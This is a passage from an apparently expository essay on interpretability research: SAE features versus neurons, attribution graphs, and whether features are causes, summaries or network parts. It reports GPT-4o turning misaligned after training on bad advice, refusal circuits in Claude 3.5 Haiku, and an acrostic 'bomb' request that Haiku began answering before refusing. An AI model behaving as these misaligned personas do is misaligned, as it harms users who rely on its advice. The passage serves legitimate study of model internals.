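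Rerunning the model for every node would take too long, so the team estimated these effects from gradients, which measure how fast m changes as a node's value changes. The simplest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference between the node's two values. The team used integrated gradients, a more accurate variant that averages the gradient over ten points between those values. They kept the nodes with large effects, then chose the arrows between them in a similar way.

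To check a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well alone as the whole model does. About 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for Gemma 2 2B. When the nodes were neurons, reaching half took around 1,500 and 50,000. The comparison flatters features, as the team acknowledged, because a single error node holds everything that an SAE missed at that point.

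Features in the circuits do different jobs. In "The girls that the teacher sees have", the verb has to agree with "girls" although "teacher" is closer. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb. The choice depends on all of these features together. But to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, the team had to accept a faithfulness of 0.21 for an 86-node circuit in Pythia, which leaves about four fifths of the performance unexplained.

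### How a model declines to answer

Grammar needs little inhibition, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example of behaviour coming from many interacting parts. It studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method in detail. An SAE rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates the work of the model's MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), the components that process each token separately. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model whose parts are 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from Haiku and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They then trace which features affected which others on the way to the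 output, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku outputs an apology that it has no record of him. In the graph, features for sport excite features that favour naming a sport, which would be a guess. A group of "can't answer" features favours the apology instead. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant excite this group, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names excite it further, and its effect outweighs that of the features that favour naming a sport.

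Michael Jordan's name activates features about him, which in turn activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the group of "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". On this account, a correct answer depends partly on stopping a refusal that was already under way.

The graph's arrows describe the replacement model, so the team tested them by editing Haiku itself. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". The same circuit may explain a mistake that Haiku makes without any editing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because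 the name was familiar, and Haiku declined to answer when the team inhibited them strongly enough.

Not every test worked. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse to say what sport Jordan plays, and most of the interesting effects needed edits much larger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say that they get satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they published are among the successes.

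Everything in this circuit passes through the "can't answer" features, and a realist can point out that they look like a single variable for declining. But some convergence is inevitable, because the model has to end up raising the probability of one next word. The "can't answer" features also come late in the circuit and combine many influences, unlike a common cause such as a tumour, which comes early and produces many effects.

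Many features also contribute to refusals of harmful requests. Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but not for cleaning with both together, which produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers activate more general "harmful request" features, which then activate features for refusing. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential and strongly connected to one another. Their decoder directions fell into several loose groups, so describing refusal as a single direction would be too simple.

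One part of a network can still matter much more than the others. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the fall to attention. Attention from one token to another depends on products of feature values, one from each token. Here, a refusal feature at the later token combined with harm-detection features at earlier ones to reduce attention to the correct answer. Neither kind of feature could do this alone, because a product is zero if either value is zero. Yet steering against just the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

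These results are preliminary, and the team compares them to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. If they hold up, fixing a behaviour by changing one feature is only weak evidence against the view that behaviour comes from many interacting parts, because disabling either of two interacting parts removes the effect of their interaction.

### Drivers and protectors

The toxic persona experiments covered only features that became more active when GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. In a follow-up from December 2025, OpenAI took the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most and steered the misaligned models towards each in turn. Several restored good behaviour. Of the ten most effective, seven relate to explanations, advice or answers to questions, which is roughly what one would expect if training had weakened the character of a helpful assistant. The other three respond to sad news, quotations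 in official announcements, and legal or financial jargon.

The feature that had fallen the most was also the most effective. Steering with it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, while all the other restoring features made the answers less coherent. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. In ordinary web text it is active on instructional writing, and in chats it is most active at the marker that starts each assistant reply.

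"Restoring" slightly overstates what the team did in this experiment. They added a fixed amount of the feature's direction at every token, with a length 0.4 times that of a typical activation, rather than returning the feature to its value before the bad training. An addition of that size could hide a malicious tendency without undoing whatever produced it. The low incoherence makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

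The team also steered the original GPT-4o away from these features. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make it misbehave, whereas the misaligned persona features could either cause misbehaviour or correct it. OpenAI describes the misaligned personas as driving misconduct and the assistant features as protecting against it.

The two kinds of feature do not seem to be opposite ends of a single scale from helpful to malicious. If they were, the answers should have become more villainous when the team steered away from the assistant persona. Instead, another language model described them as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

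At least two variables therefore seem to be involved, but two variables don't make a network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves if

driver − protector ≥ 1

In the original model, the driver is 0 and the protector is 1. Removing the protector brings the total to 0, which doesn't change the model's behaviour. Raising the driver to 3 brings the total to 2, and the model misbehaves. After bad training, the driver is 1.5 and the protector is 0, so the total is 1.5. Either raising the protector to 1 or removing the driver is now enough to restore good behaviour. This reproduces OpenAI's asymmetry, although the driver and the protector have no effect on each other.

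Infectious diseases have the same structure. Someone with a weakened immune system does not get tuberculosis without the bacteria, and a strong immune system can control the bacteria. Most doctors would still call this one disease with one cause. Evidence that the toxic persona feature suppresses the assistant persona feature, or the reverse, would favour a network explanation. The steering results do not provide this evidence, because training could have changed both features separately.

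### Feedback through the text

The two persona features could not have acted on each other directly, because both come from one SAE on one middle layer. Within a single run of the model, effects pass only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. An edit in the middle layer can change the layers above it, but not what the middle layer computes for the text already there. If steering with one feature immediately changed the measured activation of the other at the same layer and token, that would be because their directions overlap. Earlier features can inhibit later ones, as in the question about Jordan, but later features cannot affect earlier ones.

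In psychiatry, network theory relies on loops between symptoms to explain how a disorder outlasts its trigger. A language model differs in that it can have a loop only through its own output. Each token it produces becomes part of its input, so what the late layers did can then affect the early layers.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which the text contained information that the model had not put together internally. A user gave Haiku a phrase whose initials spell "bomb" and asked how to make one. In the attribution graph, separate features contributed letters to the answer, but no feature combined them into the idea of a bomb. Haiku wrote the word, began to answer, and only then refused. Once the word was in the text, features that respond to "bomb" could activate.

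Emergent misalignment persists across conversations because training has changed the model's weights. Its persistence differs from that of depression, since each conversation starts with fresh text and a loop from an earlier one cannot be sustaining the behaviour. Within one conversation, though, a malicious answer might make another more likely. To test this, an experimenter could steer a normal model towards the toxic persona for one answer, stop steering, and see whether the misconduct continues. If it does, and replacing the first answer with a harmless one ends it, the conversation's text was sustaining the misconduct.

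The one-way flow also makes experiments easier. Within a single run of a language model, the effects of an edit cannot feed back and change the variable that the experimenter set. Such feedback was one of de Boer and colleagues' worries about intervening on symptoms.

### Neurons as the parts

An MLP neuron computes a number a from the residual stream and adds a × w back to it, where w is a vector that stays fixed after training. A feature's contribution, z_i D_i, has the same form. But neurons are clearly part of the model, which computes a each time it runs, while z_i comes from an encoder that researchers attached. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to be unreadable mixtures and circuits made of neurons seemed enormous.

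*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neuron circuits looked large partly because of what earlier studies counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for any single coordinate of an activation, including the coordinates of an MLP's output. That output is the sum of vectors from all the MLP's neurons, so one active neuron changes nearly every coordinate. Arora and colleagues instead counted the values of *a*, the neurons' activations before this sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, that made circuits for the same grammar tasks about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

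A better way of estimating effects closed the rest of the gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, can be noisy in deep models, so the team computed gradients through a simplified copy of the model, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that matches it on the given input. They used the copy only to choose neurons, and evaluated the circuits in the original model. A circuit of about 200 neurons was then almost perfectly faithful on sentences the team had not used to find it, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of the ability.

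Arora and colleagues also repeated one of the attribution-graph studies using neurons. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also has a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed Haiku's answer to "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama that perform the same steps, including the one from city to state, and could change the answer by steering them. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such circuits, describes the two findings as very similar.

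Different models, broken down into different units, showed the same two steps. "Texas" may therefore be a variable in the sense of the previous section, a summary that also causes the answer, whether we add it up from features or from neurons.

### Are neurons readable?

A small circuit is of limited use if nobody can tell what its parts do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Another 7 per cent or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

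Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, because neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs were usually doing one job that had grown. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what counts as one job. Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily.

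A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the chosen experts' neurons raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main role concerns Colorado, and a rare second role concerns tornadoes. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

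Anthropic published two posts on the same question in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only the texts that activate it might see two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of those texts did not mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

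Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's vector w to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. This makes successful steering with SAE features less impressive, since a direction the model already had can work comparably well. But steering with a neuron's vector doesn't show that the model normally uses it to produce the same behaviour, because the neuron adds the vector only in certain contexts, while steering adds it in all of them.

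Even if individual neurons are readable, there may be too many of them to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on a token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. As the models in Google's Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post notes that the figure for Qwen excluded an expert that is always on, and that Qwen keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons when that expert is counted.

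These numbers are consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons, because that circuit covers one grammatical choice, with every other neuron held at its average value instead of zero. A full account of why a model produced a particular token would still involve a very large number of parts, as the network reading would lead us to expect, and inspecting them all would be hard.

### The realist's reply

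If Cammarata is right, realists would have to give up SAEs but could keep their main claim, that features cause the model's behaviour. A neuron with one job is effectively a causal feature, because the model computes its value, a person can state its meaning, and later layers respond to it. The findings would count against the view that a second network has to extract features, and also against the view that researchers merely impose readable variables on the model.

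SAEs may not be redundant either, because they often work on the residual stream, where neurons' outputs mix. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained model near its full capacity should have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Suppose ten neurons each add a little of the same "Texas" direction, and later layers respond only to the total. The total then causes "Austin" in the way that temperature causes pressure, and no single neuron corresponds to it. An SAE could find that direction, whereas a neuron-by-neuron search would find ten partial contributions.

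A network theorist can accept all of this. A variable for Texas explains one step towards one word, and nobody doubted that insomnia is real or that it causes fatigue. The dispute is over whether a broad behaviour has a variable of its own. Shone and Dunlap's work on factual recall supports the network view. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap describe several separate paths to the answer, each of which a person can interpret. A realist could have called the neurons copies of one variable if they had all carried the same content.

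Recalling a fact is much simpler than deceiving someone. The circuits here each concern a word or two of output: a verb, a sport, a capital city or the opening of an apology. Deception can extend over a whole conversation, in which the model repeatedly reads what it has written. A graph of any single token would therefore leave out the loops that matter most in network theory.

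## Why a good fit does not settle the question

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how accurately it rebuilds a model's activations, much as psychologists judge a model of symptoms by how well it reproduces their correlations. But we can't tell from a good fit whether features are hidden causes, summaries or parts of a network, because very different causes can produce exactly the same data. A short calculation proves this for symptoms.

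### Two explanations for the same data

Take three symptoms, each either present or absent, and let S be the number present. Suppose that the probability of any particular pattern of symptoms is proportional to

exp(−1.5S + S²/2)

This expression equals 1 if S is 0 or 3, and about 0.368 if S is 1 or 2. Its values for the eight possible patterns add up to 4.207. Dividing by that total gives a probability of 0.238 for no symptoms, 0.238 for all three, and 0.087 for each of the other six patterns. Each symptom is present in half the population. The symptoms tend to occur together, because nearly half of people have either none or all three, compared with a quarter if the symptoms were unrelated.

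A network can explain this. S² equals S plus twice the number of pairs of symptoms that are present together, so the expression is the same as

exp(−S + number of pairs present)

A symptom therefore has a probability of 0.27 if neither of the others is present, 0.50 if one is, and 0.73 if both are. We can read this as three symptoms making one another more likely, with no hidden cause.

A common cause can explain it too. If t is a random number from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the average of exp(tS) is exactly exp(S²/2). The original expression is therefore equal to

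average over t of exp((t − 1.5)S)

For any fixed t, exp((t − 1.5)S) is a product with one factor for each symptom: exp(t − 1.5) if the symptom is present and 1 if it is absent. The symptoms are therefore independent given t, each with odds of exp(t − 1.5) to 1 of being present. So t is a hidden variable that satisfies local independence and accounts for the whole association. Its distribution in the population is a mixture of four bell curves, centred on 0, 1, 2 and 3, rather than the standard normal, because values of t that make symptoms likely get more weight in the total.

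The two models give every pattern the same probability, so no survey of symptoms, however large, could favour either. *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics* (Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues, 2018) credits the step involving t to the mathematician Mark Kac, who used it in 1968 to study magnets. It shows that this step turns a network with equal links between all its members into the Rasch model, a standard common cause model for exam results. Any other network of linked pairs also has an equivalent model with hidden variables, although it may need several, as *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) explains. Similarly, *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, 2017) notes that interacting components can generate continuous measurements that common cause models fit well.

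Research on intelligence has faced this problem for a century. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman attributed this to general intelligence, Godfrey Thomson argued that different tests draw on many of the same mental processes, and Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. Marsman and colleagues note that a model with one common factor would fit under all three theories, so its good fit does not favour any of them.

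### Forcing a symptom

An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that 65 per cent of people with insomnia have fatigue, so that P(fatigue | insomnia) is 0.65 in both models. Now suppose that someone forces insomnia on everybody without directly changing anything else. In the network model, the links are causal, so the probability of fatigue rises from 0.50 to 0.65. In the common-cause model, forcing insomnia does not change the hidden cause, t, so the probability of fatigue stays at 0.50. Pearl writes the probability of fatigue under this intervention as P(fatigue | do(insomnia)).

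Marsman and colleagues add that the experiment works only if symptoms do not affect the hidden cause. If losing sleep made the underlying depression worse, fatigue would become more likely under the common cause model too.

They also describe an explanation, from Joost Kruis and Gunter Maris, in which the symptoms have no causal connection. Suppose each symptom independently affects 18 per cent of the general population. A clinic admits everyone with three symptoms, about 8 per cent of people with two, 2 per cent with one and 1 per cent with none. Its patients will then show the same eight probabilities. Forcing insomnia on a patient would leave fatigue at 0.50, as it would under the common cause, so researchers could tell the two explanations apart only by studying people outside the clinic. Researchers who examine a language model only on texts where it misbehaves are also selecting cases,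 and could find associations between features that do not hold in other texts.

### What fit can rule out

Fit can still rule out some explanations. If insomnia causes fatigue and fatigue causes poor concentration, with no other links, then insomnia and poor concentration should be unrelated among people who are equally tired. A single common cause of all three cannot produce that pattern. Van Bork, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, use such differences to test networks with few links against models with one hidden variable. They also observe that an assumption that is natural in one type of model can be strange in the equivalent model of the other type, which may be a reason to prefer the first.

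However, researchers can make a common cause model more flexible if it fails such a test. Marsman and colleagues simulated data for 10,000 people at a time from a network of 20 items, and fitted a model with a common cause that had a bell-shaped distribution. The model fitted well when the links between items were weak but not when they were strong. Allowing a mixture of two bell curves then improved the fit substantially, even though the data came from a network.

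Adding hidden variables gives even more freedom, and different models can then fit the same data. In the example above, we can replace t with three hidden variables, each affecting a different pair of symptoms. If each symptom has odds of exp(u + v − 2) to 1, where u and v are the two hidden variables that affect it, a suitable joint distribution of the three again gives exactly the same eight probabilities. So even if we were certain that the causes are hidden, we couldn't tell from the data whether one cause affects all the symptoms or three causes affect two each. An SAE has tens of thousands or even millions of hidden variables, so there are more ways for two different SAEs to fit equally well.

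### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters. They trained two SAEs with different seeds, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both.

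The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features of two dictionaries to maximise their total similarity. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoders as when they compared decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. That threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but only 42 per cent of the features counted as shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

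Some features that appeared in only one dictionary were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Anyone who had trained only the SAE containing the Supreme Court feature would have had no reason to doubt it.

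Agreement between dictionaries fell as they grew and as more features were active on each token, though it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. The disagreement is a serious problem for the realist, who predicted that other dictionaries should find any variable that belongs to the model.

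SAEs of different sizes also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others served the same function as similar features it already had. The team also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of another SAE, treating each direction as an activation. Many directions were combinations of simpler ones, as "red circle" combines "red" and "circle".

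Leask and colleagues infer that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the features of large ones are not basic units, and they suggest choosing whichever size suits the task. That is how one would choose a summary, but a feature made of simpler ones could still be a cause, just as water puts out fires even though it consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

### A proof of non-uniqueness

Some of the disagreement between seeds has a mathematical explanation. Many language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which help control attention. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can make activations vary mostly along one direction, which accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

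Suppose this direction is (1, 0, 0) and a model's activation is (10, 0, 0). An SAE can rebuild the activation with one feature in the direction (1, 0, 0), at a value of 10. It can also use two features at 10 each, in the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), because their second coordinates cancel. The directions (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) work too. Any feature from one of these pairs has a similarity of only 0.25 with any feature from the other. If one dictionary contained the first pair and another contained the second, Paulo and Belrose's method would match none of their features, even though both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly.

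Delisle and Tan prove that for activations along a single direction, infinitely many TopK SAEs have zero reconstruction error if at least two features can be active at once. Two such dictionaries can be arbitrarily dissimilar. The proof concerns an idealised case, but the trained SAEs behaved similarly. Delisle and Tan trained up to five SAEs per model with different seeds, and ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was removed from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

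Cancellation explains why the most important features are the least reproducible. Removing the feature (0.5, 0.87, 0) from the example leaves (5, −8.7, 0), which has a large second coordinate that the original activation lacked. This added component makes the model's predictions worse, so the feature appears important. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounted for less of the variance, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 features recurred.

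A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their values are. In the example, the aligned feature needs a total activation of 10, and either pair needs 20. Delisle and Tan therefore added a penalty on total activation, and the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1 per cent, so fit and sparsity barely distinguish these dictionaries.

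Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards had a similar effect. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. But across the whole dictionary, only 44 to 68 per cent of features recurred, with or without this correction. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important features failed to recur, but not most of the failures among the rest.

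### Good scores from random networks

Sensible labels don't show that a model uses its features, because an untrained model's features can have them too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and automated methods still produced plausible descriptions of the features. One likely reason is that even a random network responds consistently to its input, so a feature that detects a particular word can exist before the network has learned to do anything with that word.

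*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) left the language model unchanged and tested SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026). A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that training found the language model's own variables.

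Statistical tests can filter out some chance associations. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) examined 512 very active features of Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with similar correlations to the other features but no information of its own about whether a review was positive. A feature passed if it predicted the review's sentiment better than its knockoff did by a large enough margin. The method selected 129 features, using a cut-off designed to keep false discoveries to about 10 per cent of the selected features on average.

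Enkhbayar describes the other three quarters as noise or spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a feature that is irrelevant to sentiment might matter for grammar. The guarantee also depends on treating the features as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for variables that are usually zero. The test concerns the reviews' labels, not what Pythia does. A barometer would pass a similar test for predicting storms, even though it doesn't cause them, if atmospheric pressure was not among the other variables.

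### What the realist can save

The strongest evidence for the realist is that many features recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95, again requiring a similarity of 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs), and about 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent).

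Removing stable features also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio the team chose because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention word fragments and punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and meanings. The difference in importance need not conflict with Delisle and Tan's results, because the features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary. Over all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for the more important ones to recur.

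Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, even though automated descriptions of the features could still score highly. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned in training, and researchers can use it to distinguish trained models from random ones when description scores do not.

A realist can argue that even where features don't recur, the SAEs found the same structure but divided it up differently. Suppose that a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. One SAE might learn features for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Each can rebuild every point on the circle with at most two active features. The closest features from the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.5, so they would not count as shared. But both dictionaries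 describe the same circle, and the model's variable is the position on it. Usha Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that we should expect different seeds to produce different features for multidimensional concepts like this.

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence for this. Unstable features from different runs occupied similar regions of activation space, and axes fitted to one SAE's unstable features worked nearly as well for another's. In an artificial test, they generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team says this shows how instability can arise, not that all unstable features arise this way. GPT-2's unstable features also occupy a large region, with an effective size of about 60 per cent of the available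 dimensions, so different runs would overlap a good deal by chance.

With this defence, the realist gives up part of the original claim. If the model's variable is a position on a circle, then "noon" and "1 p.m." are values of that variable rather than separate variables, and a researcher who ablates the noon feature removes part of a description of the time. The realist would have to claim that the position on the circle, rather than the noon feature, causes the model's behaviour.

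Recurrence doesn't establish causation either, because a summary can also be perfectly reproducible. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer every time, and nobody concludes that its components must be causes. The choice of training objective also affects stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with the older penalty on activation size had 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but at similar sparsity they accounted for 83 per cent of the variance, against 89 per cent for TopK SAEs. We can't tell from these figures which kind came closer to the model's own variables.

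Some apparent agreement between SAEs may also come from shared initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google's Gemma Scope collection used the same seed for every SAE, which may explain why other researchers could match its features across layers. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAEs agree more across seeds, similarly attributes the stability of the archetypal SAE, an earlier design, to shared initialisation.

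### Reading and setting the values

In psychiatry, nobody can read the value of η, and inducing one symptom in a person without affecting others is hard as well as ethically fraught. Researchers can read every internal value of a language model, change any of them, and run the model again on the same text. They can also rule out some direct links without an experiment, because features in the same layer cannot affect one another at the same token.

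The three-symptom experiment therefore has a practical counterpart. Suppose a feature in an early layer and one in a later layer tend to be active on the same texts. An experimenter can take texts on which both are inactive, add the early feature's usual contribution to the activation, and see whether the later feature becomes active. If it does, the edited direction affects the later feature. If it doesn't, both features probably depend on something else in the text or the model.

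Experiments can also compare dictionaries that fit equally well. Two SAEs may both have a feature labelled "noon" but give it different directions, so activating it changes the model's activations differently. Running the model with each edit would show which one makes the model write as if it were noon.

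## What steering and ablation experiments show

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a feature's activity on ordinary prompts does not, in general, reveal what an edit to it would do. The usual method of finding features relies on the assumption that it does. Researchers run a model on ordinary prompts, pick out the features that are most active when it behaves in a certain way, and then steer with those features or ablate them.

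### Why ordinary prompts do not fix the effect of an edit

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h_1 and h_2, which are equal on every prompt a researcher tries, and the model's output is 1 when both are 1, 2 when both are 2, and so on. The model might be computing h_1, h_2 or 5h_1 − 4h_2, since all three formulas fit. More prompts of the same kind would not distinguish them, because h_1 never changes without h_2. If the researcher instead adds 1 to h_1 and leaves h_2 alone, the output rises by 1 if the formula is h_1, stays the same if it is h_2, and rises by 5 if it is 5h_1 − 4h_2.

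The general argument works the same way. Let F(h) be some output of the model when the activation is h, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. Choose any direction ζ (zeta) at right angles to all the differences between the activations on the researcher's prompts, and define

F'(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h_0)

where h_0 is one of those activations. The added term is zero on every prompt, so the data cannot distinguish F from F'. But if an edit adds Δ to h, its effect under F' differs from its effect under F by ζ · Δ. Depending on ζ, that difference can be any positive or negative number, unless Δ is itself a combination of the differences between prompts. No correlation, average or statistical test on those prompts can recover the missing information.

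How much this matters depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the activations in a group could differ in at most ten directions out of thousands, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. Activations from a large and varied sample would differ in more directions.

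A researcher who has the model's weights can get the missing information from the output's gradient, ∇F(h). The edit's intervention attribution is the average of Δ · ∇F(h) over the prompts. One gradient calculation per prompt is enough for all the features in the dictionary.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that ranks features by how well their activity predicts the output had selected 39 features for questions of this kind. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size, so the 23rd feature had evidently been lowering the correct answer's probability. Gradients predicted both changes closely. The team chose this example afterwards, by a rule that required the gradient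 method to have done better, so we can't use it to estimate how common such cases are.

The team's larger experiment is better evidence. They ablated features one at a time in four models, on tasks including factual recall and simple arithmetic. When an ablation had an effect, gradients were right 91 to 97 per cent of the time about whether the answer would become more or less probable. Linear probes, which predict the output from how far the activation lies along a feature's direction, were right 17 to 35 per cent of the time.

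The probes did worse than guessing because they used only the final token. They predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens, and "no change" counted as a wrong answer, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Probes that averaged over all the tokens almost never predicted no change, but the direction of effect they predicted still differed from the gradients' in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

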